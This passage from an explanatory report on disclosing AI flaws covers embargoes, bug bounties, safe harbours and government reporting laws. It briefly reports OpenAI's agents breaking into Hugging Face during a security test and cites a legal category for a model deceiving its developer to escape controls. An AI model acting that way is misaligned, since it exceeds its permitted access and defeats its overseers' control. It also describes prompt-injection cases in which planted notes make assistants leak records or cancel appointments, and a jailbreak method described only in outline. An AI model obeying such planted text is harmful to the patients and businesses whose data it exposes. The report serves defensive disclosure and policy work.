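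Stanley said his projects were handling so many private reports that they were breaking more embargoes by accident, and that going public would let more people help with repairs. He advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary. About 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tried to reduce these problems instead. In June they launched Akrites, a shared response team with one standard disclosure process for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

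The disagreement is largely about how often people rediscover the same flaw. The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw before it ends. At a hypothetical rate of 1% a day, the chance of at least one rediscovery is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. At 0.1% a day, it is 9% and 3%, which makes a long embargo much more reasonable. The kernel team's same-day duplicates suggest a rate well above 1% for the bugs it receives, but they don't establish the rate for a bug that took an expert and a powerful model weeks to find.

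### How far does this apply to flaws in AI systems?

It applies almost fully to the ordinary code around a model. Many tools for building agents are open source, so an attacker can run a language model over the same files the researcher examined and read the patch as soon as it appears.

A hosted model is harder to search for flaws because the attacker can't read its filters and has to keep sending requests to a company that may notice and close the account. Rediscovery is still possible, since people outside the research teams independently found both the ChatGPT repetition trick and the model-stealing method. These are only two cases, but both happened before AI tools made searching easier.

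Early publication brings fewer benefits for a hosted model than for open-source software, because volunteers can help Tarreau write a better patch but can't retrain OpenAI's filters. The kernel's compromise of describing the bug and withholding the reproducer also works poorly for jailbreaks, because a description such as "ask for it in Morse code" is enough to reproduce the attack.

The likelihood of rediscovery is therefore a good reason for AI companies to repair jailbreaks quickly and tell other affected developers at once, but not a good reason to post the prompts. A finder who expects others to find the same jailbreak within weeks should press for a short deadline, keep the jailbreak private until it passes, and then publish a limited notice.

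### Three invented cases

The dental firm has stopped its assistant from emailing strangers, and its logs show no leaks except the researcher's own tests with invented patients. The vendor has had its allotted time to respond and users need do nothing more, so she can publish what data was at risk, how the leak worked and how the firm closed it. She should leave the exact note out of this first account, because it was formatted as an automatic error message and the same format may work on the law firm's assistant, which uses the same model. She should confirm that the model's developer and host have the note, and publish it a month after the first account. If either company asks for longer, it should have to explain what it will do with the time.

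*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) is a public report of a data leak between ChatGPT users. Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's security bounty, lists the leak as fixed and gives it the top priority rating. OpenAI validated the report only after reopening it. Part of the difficulty was telling another person's real data from a hallucination. A published account of such a case should explain how the finder ruled out invented data, without reproducing the victim's records.

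**An unfixed universal jailbreak.** A researcher finds a prompt that gets three companies' models to give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. Two companies block it within three weeks. The third says it is working on a fix, but the prompt still works on day 90. That company has had enough time, but publishing the prompt would mainly help attackers.

She should publish the date of her report, its general subject, and each company's progress, including the name of the one that hasn't finished. Naming that company puts pressure on it and gives attackers little help, because they still have to find a jailbreak. She should withhold the prompt, the answers and any description of the technique that would let a reader recreate it, but give the full evidence to a coordinator who can check her claim. If somebody else posts the prompt, she can discuss how it works, but the answers should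 stay private. If she had submitted the jailbreak through either biology bounty, she would need the company's consent to publish even this limited notice.

**The vendor may refuse to recognise a flaw.** Another planted note makes the dental assistant cancel other patients' appointments in 15 of 20 tries. The firm closes the report, replying that this is expected behaviour because clinics gave the assistant permission to change the calendar. Waiting 90 days before publishing would achieve nothing because the firm plans no repair.

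The researcher should first ask a coordinator to look at the evidence, in case she has misunderstood the product or the firm has misunderstood her. Anthropic does something similar when it finds flaws in other people's software. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, it aims to take the report to an outside coordinator and publish when the normal deadline expires. If the maintainer replies but disagrees about severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's judgement unless it has credible evidence of attacks.

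If the coordinator agrees with her, the researcher can publish within a few weeks, and the firm has little ground to object because it calls the behaviour normal. Clinics can protect themselves by removing the assistant's permission to change the calendar, so her notice should begin with that setting. She should include her success rate and the firm's explanation so that clinics can judge the dispute for themselves. She should leave out the working note until clinics have had time to change the setting.

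## What legal protection and payment do outside researchers get?

If a researcher publishes a flaw that the dental firm calls normal behaviour, the firm may accuse her of breaking its terms of use. Anyone who tests an AI system uninvited takes on that risk as soon as they start testing. A company can remove some of a tester's legal risks, but others depend on prosecutors or on businesses the tester has never dealt with.

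| Risk | Where it comes from | Can the company waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for breach of terms | Terms of use, which may ban jailbreaks, reverse engineering or automated data collection | Yes |
| Loss of the account | The same terms | Yes |
| Computer-misuse case | Laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Its own claim, but not a prosecution |
| Copyright claim | Laws against copying works or bypassing the technical locks on them | Only for its own works |
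| Possession of illegal output | Criminal law, for instance on sexual images of children | No |
| Claim by another business | A host or tool maker whose system the test touched | No |

Losing an account is probably the most common risk for outside researchers. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre said this had happened in many cases and at many companies. He added that some researchers worry about hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

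A company's permission makes a computer-misuse case much weaker, because the offence depends on access being unauthorised, but it can't bind a prosecutor. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who makes the AI dental assistant leak records is looking for a security flaw in the usual sense, but someone who checks whether it favours patients with English-sounding names may not be.

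Copyright is harder to waive because a model can reproduce other people's work. If a tester gets a chatbot to recite a novel, the developer can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind the novelist. US law also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a model's safeguards are such a lock. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful output. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supported an exemption.

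The Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for outside AI research in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms, including terms of use and account suspensions. An exemption would not change these. This seems right, since most of the researchers' complaints were about terms and bans. The companies can therefore do more than the Office to solve the problem. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

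### How one safe harbour works

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 has a safe harbour of two sentences. The first contains a promise and three conditions:

- "in our sole determination". Anthropic decides whether a tester acted in good faith. It generally presumes so if she follows its guidelines, which tell her to do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, keep no data and attack only her own accounts. They also require her to obey all applicable laws, which is awkward because the uncertainty of those laws is one reason she needs the promise.
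- "in accordance with this Policy". The protection depends on following the rest of the document, including its rules on publication.
- "we will not pursue any legal action". This rules out a lawsuit by Anthropic. It doesn't stop Anthropic from closing her account, and it contains no explicit promise not to report her to the police. GitHub does promise not to notify law enforcement of good-faith violations.
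- "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws". If a court orders Anthropic to hand over her emails, it will have to do so.

Anthropic's policy requires reports to be unconditional and free of extortion or threats. A tester who demands money for the details loses her legal protection. Politely mentioning a 90-day deadline is probably not a threat, but she could still lose protection if she publishes on day 90 without Anthropic's written confirmation. The policy asks her to wait for that confirmation, and the safe harbour covers only people who follow the policy.

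If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that people have already disclosed, but a researcher who is still testing has no such assurance.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, recommends stronger terms on two of these points. It says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that if the two sides can't agree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. It also says protection should apply by default, because tying it to terms that a researcher accepts when she submits a report leaves it unclear whether her earlier testing is protected.

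### The gap around jailbreaks

Anthropic's bounty treats jailbreaks as out of scope and invites researchers to email them to a separate address. Researchers who do so can't be sure that the safe harbour covers them. "Out of scope" may mean only that Anthropic won't pay, but it may also mean that the research was not "in accordance with this Policy". The company's older disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, was clearer but less generous, listing adversarial testing of models among the things it did not cover.

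OpenAI's rules of July 2024 refused payment for jailbreaks but promised safe harbour for research on model issues that followed its policy. Other companies could make the same promise without paying more bounties. They could still withhold protection from people who never report what they find or who post dangerous answers online.

A company's promise not to sue would not protect a tester from losing her account. She may need to send 100 forbidden requests to measure how often a jailbreak works, and the company's filters can't easily distinguish her from an attacker.

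In March 2024, Longpre and others proposed two voluntary commitments to deal with both problems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and anyone suspended by mistake could appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies would not choose only people they expected to be friendly. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

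Attackers could abuse a technical safe harbour by calling themselves researchers. Independent vetting would catch some of them. The company could also keep its filters on to block dangerous answers while leaving an account open. It would still have to tolerate many more attempts from that account, so vetting matters most where one successful answer could do great harm.

### Who has adopted these terms?

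In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) yet offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from any terms of use that would restrict it, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, help make it known that she acted in good faith. The text covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias.

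This is much better than Anthropic's clause, but it still has gaps. The exemption removes the usual reason for suspending a researcher, but the company doesn't promise to restore an account that its filters have closed. HackerOne also says that adopting the text does not change a programme's scope. If a programme lists a chatbot as a product to test but excludes jailbreaks, the sensible reading is that jailbreak research is protected but unpaid, though a cautious researcher would want written confirmation.

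The company also can't authorise tests on anybody else's system. If the dental firm adopted the text, its cloud host could still take legal action against the researcher. GitHub partly addresses this problem. Before it gives an affected company even anonymous details of a report, it notifies the researcher and gets the company's commitment not to take legal action against her. The dental firm could ask its host for the same commitment.

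There seems to be no public count of the companies that have adopted the AI text, and no leading model developer appears to have announced that it has. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May policy, the fields for both of the platform's safe harbours are blank, which may mean that Anthropic declined them or that nobody filled them in. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a rival platform, and Google and Microsoft run their own, but any of these companies could still use the AI text. IBM (2025) has its own safe harbour, but defines good-faith research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability, so a test for bias might not qualify.

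HackerOne's older safe harbour covers ordinary security research. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found it in 171 of 590 programmes, or 29%. The AI version is probably less common, because companies have to choose it, while HackerOne switches the older one on by default for new programmes.

The same audit found that 131 programmes banned automated testing and only two explicitly allowed it. These figures are rough because pwnkit sorted the policies by keyword search. A ban aimed at scanners could also apply to someone who uses a short script to repeat a prompt 100 times.

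### What companies pay

Researchers earn security awards for finding ways to get at data, accounts or systems that an attacker shouldn't reach, and safety awards for finding ways to make an AI product behave harmfully, even if nobody has broken in. The table gives the highest published awards.

| Company | Finding | Kind of award | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exceptional critical vulnerability | Security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
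| OpenAI | Other critical vulnerability in a core product | Security | $30,000 before bonuses |
| Google | Attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship AI product | Security | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft | AI vulnerability in its Dynamics 365 or Power Platform business software (April 2025) | Security | $30,000 |
| OpenAI | Abuse or safety flaw in an agent (March 2026) | Safety | $7,500 |
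| OpenAI | Universal jailbreak in biology | Safety | $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak in biology | Safety | $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Safety | Nothing |

OpenAI's $172,000 maximum consists of its existing $100,000 base plus bonuses added in November 2026. The company had raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Most finders will benefit more from the higher payment ranges that Pogorelec describes for medium, high and critical findings. The midpoints of those ranges more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, so people who had reported promptly did not lose much.

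How a company classifies a flaw can affect how much it pays the finder. If a planted email makes an assistant leak someone's inbox, Google treats this as theft of sensitive data and, for a flagship product, pays up to $15,000 before bonuses. OpenAI lists the hijacking of a user's agent under its safety bounty, where the maximum was $7,500 at launch, according to Quinn, although the victim loses the same emails. OpenAI's finders therefore have a reason to describe a hijack as unauthorised access to data, which belongs in the better-paid security programme. Finders shouldn't need to guess which description pays more, even though OpenAI's staff can move the report.

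Bounty programs across the industry don't generally pay less for AI flaws than for other bugs. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that publish prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws and ordinary bugs, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary bugs.

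### What the money does to the work

Bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the flaws itself, according to earlier research that Piao and colleagues cite. Bounties can also improve the quality of reports. OpenAI pays more for good reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and repair the flaw.

But researchers tend to look for the flaws that pay. A universal jailbreak for biology can earn $35,000 from Anthropic, while an equally general one for hacking earns nothing. A researcher with limited time who needs the income will probably choose biology or ordinary security bugs. It is reasonable to pay more to prevent a pandemic than a break-in, but paying nothing for cyber jailbreaks is hard to defend after one took Anthropic's best public model offline for 19 days.

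The advertised maximum is also a poor guide to what a finder can expect to earn. Suppose an agent hijack would pay $7,500, the chance that the company accepts the report is 50%, and the chance that nobody has already reported the problem is 40%. The expected payment is $7,500 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $1,500, or $25 an hour for 60 hours of work, before the cost of using the model. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a professional might prefer a smaller bounty with clearer rules.

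Duplication is a common reason that researchers don't get paid. Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce, and it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That works well for ordinary code. With prompt injection, a company could argue that ten leaks all happen because the model obeys planted text, and pay once. It would be fairer to pay one bounty for each separate fix needed.

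Finders also can't check a company's claim that it already knew about a flaw. Anthropic gave that reason for paying nothing for the alphabet attack. A company could show the finder the date and a summary of its earlier record. Paying only the first person to report a flaw encourages haste. According to pwnkit, HackerOne's new conduct rules in May 2026 listed mass-submitting weak reports to claim priority as a form of AI misuse. The penalties rise from a final warning to a 12-month suspension and then a permanent ban.

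Severity ratings are another frequent source of conflict, because they determine the payment and the company usually makes the final decision. OpenAI's 2024 rules let it change a rating at its sole discretion, though it promised a detailed explanation for any downgrade. An explanation is useful, but it doesn't provide a way to contest the rating. A finder who disagrees has little leverage, because publishing the dispute may break the programme's confidentiality terms and lose her the safe harbour. The independent appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak ratings would also help here, at least for the larger awards.

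### Support other than money

Many researchers need access more than they need a prize. Anthropic's biology programme gives testers free model access, so they don't have to pay for hundreds of attempts, and Anthropic knows in advance that they will be attacking the model. OpenAI had funded 28 outside research projects by March 2025 and was starting to offer small grants of credit for using its models, according to ITPro.

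The best access tends to go to people the companies choose. OpenAI runs a network of selected outside testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models alongside its own staff to attack its defences. These arrangements probably find serious flaws, but researchers OpenAI doesn't select may have only ordinary accounts, which they could lose.

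Anthropic's security bounty requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to their requests. Anthropic uses this information to investigate reports, but it could also make ordinary accounts safer for researchers by having a person review any account identified this way before a filter suspends it. That would provide much of the technical safe harbour that Longpre and others proposed, with little extra work. Attackers could register too, so the reviewer would have to look at what the account was doing.

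Public credit can help a student or academic more than a small bounty. OpenAI offers to credit reporters by name or alias in its advisories and CVE entries. This offer helps little when a company fixes a flaw without publishing anything, which often happens with AI systems.

A reliable contact is even easier for a company to provide than credit. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic gives security testers an address where they can ask whether a planned test is allowed, and it promises to acknowledge their reports within three business days. Because these promises are in the security bounty policy, a person who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic's separate address for jailbreak reports can't count on an answer or an acknowledgement.

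## What must companies report to governments?

The firm doesn't have to tell any government about the planted note as long as the dental researcher is the only person who has used it, because the vulnerability counts as unexploited. If a criminal then plants the same note in a real clinic's system, the vulnerability is being actively exploited, and a European law gives the firm 24 hours to report it. Most laws written for AI apply even later, once an incident has caused serious harm.

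Each law defines "incident" differently, so companies can't rely on the word alone to know what they must report. Longpre and colleagues count any real-world event that breaks a policy as an incident, while California's law generally requires deaths, injuries or enormous damage.

### The laws and their deadlines

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 hours, final report later |
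| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

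The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that requires companies to report vulnerabilities themselves. Before the Act, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of the Act's other rules apply only from December 2027. According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

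A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on someone else's system without permission, as Scandog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains, so the researcher's tests on her own copy don't count. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past attacks, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, even for a product the manufacturer no longer supports.

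Companies must submit a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The 14-day deadline fits AI flaws awkwardly because the 14 days don't begin if a company has only a plan to retrain its model.

The Act also does not cover some AI products. It covers software that customers install, plus any remote processing the software needs to work, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. The dental program is covered because clinics run it on their own servers, but a chatbot available only on its developer's website may not be, even if it holds far more private data.

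The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, for many uses until December 2027.

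Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models, but the EU's code of practice does. A developer that signs the code promises a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta decided not to. Developers that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

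SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its 15-day reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, as ZwillGen notes, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes it as applying only to large developers. When there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

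California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

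Large developers must also send the state, every three months by default, a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Under the bill text published by Sidley, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so the state doesn't rely only on developers' own reports.

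The United States still has no general federal duty of this kind. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule that would put the law into force was expected in September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but it was still waiting for White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

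### An invented theft in Lyon and Los Angeles

Suppose the dental firm is based in Ireland and sells its program in France and California. Its assistant runs on an American developer's frontier model.

On Monday 2 November 2026, the researcher reports the planted note. The firm finds no sign that anyone else has used it, so no reporting deadline begins.

At 9 am on Monday 9 November, a clinic in Lyon complains that its assistant has emailed the appointment book to a stranger, and forwards the email containing the planted note that caused it. This is reliable evidence of an attack, so the firm should assume that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting period has started, although its engineers haven't yet replicated anything in the clinic's system. The early warning is due by 9 am on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 am on Thursday. Both go to Ireland's response team, because the firm has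 its main establishment there. The Irish team then passes the information to its French counterpart.

**Tuesday 10 November.** According to the logs, the attacker also took records from a clinic in Los Angeles. Under SB 53, the firm doesn't have to report the theft, because it has never trained a frontier model. The developer doesn't have to report it either, because the theft injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

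On **Friday 13 November**, the firm releases an update that stops the assistant from emailing strangers. The model can still be misled, but the update should count as a corrective measure, so the final report on the vulnerability is due by 27 November. The theft of medical information is probably also a severe incident, and the final report on that would be due around mid-December.

Article 73 of the AI Act would not normally apply, because an assistant that handles bookings and email is not usually a high-risk system. Article 55 might apply, but it concerns the model's developer, which may not know about the theft until the firm tells it. The developer would then have to decide whether the theft was a serious incident. It arguably was, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. If so, a developer that had signed the code would have 15 days to report it after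 learning that its model was involved.

Privacy law also applies, whether or not AI was involved. The Lyon clinic generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell France's data protection authority. California's separate law on data breaches may require notice to the Los Angeles patients.

What the firm must report depends heavily on how it sells its product. If clinics had used the assistant only through the firm's website, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadlines would probably not have applied, even though the attacker would have stolen the same records. Privacy law might then have set the only fixed deadline.

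A jailbreak can be much more dangerous than this theft without triggering a reporting deadline. If a researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and nobody has used it, the company has no attack to report under the Cyber Resilience Act and no harm to report under the AI Act or SB 53. The same was probably true of the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 directive, so these laws would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone in government about it.

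### The American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Security Agency, CISA and others. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't duplicate each other's work, checks what they find, and helps prioritize repairs and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

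The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving vulnerabilities. A senior official told reporters that participants will use models including Anthropic's Mythos to look for more (CyberScoop, *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make one (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

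CyberScoop reported that officials had worked with Carnegie Mellon to develop a new platform for reports. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the new Gold Eagle platform sends selected reports to VINCE, the system that CERT/CC has used since 2020. This is reassuring because CERT/CC's staff already know how to find vendors and agree on a publication date.

Gold Eagle is mainly for bugs that AI finds in ordinary software. A leak in the dental program might qualify, but the order does not mention jailbreaks or a model's general tendency to follow instructions in planted text. It therefore serves a different purpose from the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks.

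Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement left unclear which companies would take part, how long findings would stay among them, and whether a software maker could warn its own customers about a vulnerability found through the programme. If it can't, joining Gold Eagle could delay the warning that a clinic needs. Geller reports that experts nonetheless think the initiative could help organisations decide what to patch first.

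### What companies have promised

The same executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, this may not be interpreted as a licensing requirement. The White House presented the finished framework to developers in August but kept the text private, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the framework as voluntary.

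Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by models still under development. This gap had just become a practical problem, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Axios, state laws did not cover the break-in. SB 53 shows why, since a break-in can be alarming without meeting the law's thresholds of deaths or $1 billion in damage.

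On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

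As Mascellino describes the accord, it includes no promise to tell the government about incidents. The auditors and internal teams report to the board. Anthropic has separately promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and, according to SC Media, to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. These promises cover dangers that the laws don't cover, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and could withdraw the promises.

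### Should governments hear before the facts are clear?

Early notice is useful mainly because a government can warn people the company can't reach. The dental firm doesn't know that a law firm's assistant runs on the same model. A national response team that received reports from both firms could notice that the same fake error message had worked against both products, and warn other businesses before either firm finished its investigation. A legal deadline also helps when a company would rather not report.

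Early reports are less accurate. After 24 hours the dental firm may not know whether an attacker planted the note or a receptionist pasted it in by mistake. A government that acts on the first warning may switch off a useful product over a misunderstanding, or over a flaw whose severity is still disputed, as it was with Fable 5. More time would let the firm replicate the attack, but a real attacker could use that time to rob more clinics.

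Governments can also leak the reports they receive. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law, warns that the EU's new platform will hold a constantly updated list of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses on the continent. If a product is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA may receive the report, and each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Some agencies could also use such a list to break into systems. The National Security Agency, which the Treasury had to consult about Gold Eagle, defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw is useful for that only while it stays unfixed.

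The Cyber Resilience Act reduces these risks in several ways. It requires reports only about vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already has, which keeps the list much shorter. The early warning can be brief, and the 72-hour notification need only describe the flaw and the attack in general terms, so the dental firm doesn't have to attach the working note. The firm can also mark how sensitive the information is. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it on, under conditions the Commission set out in December 2025. The manufacturer must still report to that team.

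California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Officials may still send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. That wording lets an official send a report despite those risks.

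Gold Eagle had the weakest published safeguards when it opened. The executive order requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when developers give the government access to their models, but its paragraph on the clearinghouse requires neither for vulnerabilities. K&L Gates found no guidance on confidentiality by late July. A 2015 law can protect companies from lawsuits and public records requests when they share threat information, but only if they meet its conditions. The law had lapsed more than once and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities.

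A government usually doesn't need a working attack to send a useful warning. For the dental leak, it needs the name of the product, the feature to switch off, and the fact that someone is stealing data. Companies could send this within 24 hours at little risk and withhold the planted note until an agency had a specific use for it, such as testing another product. A dangerous jailbreak is harder to report this way, because an agency can't judge its severity without the prompt and the answers. The safest arrangement is probably for a few named specialists to examine the evidence on the developer's systems, so the government doesn't have to store a copy.
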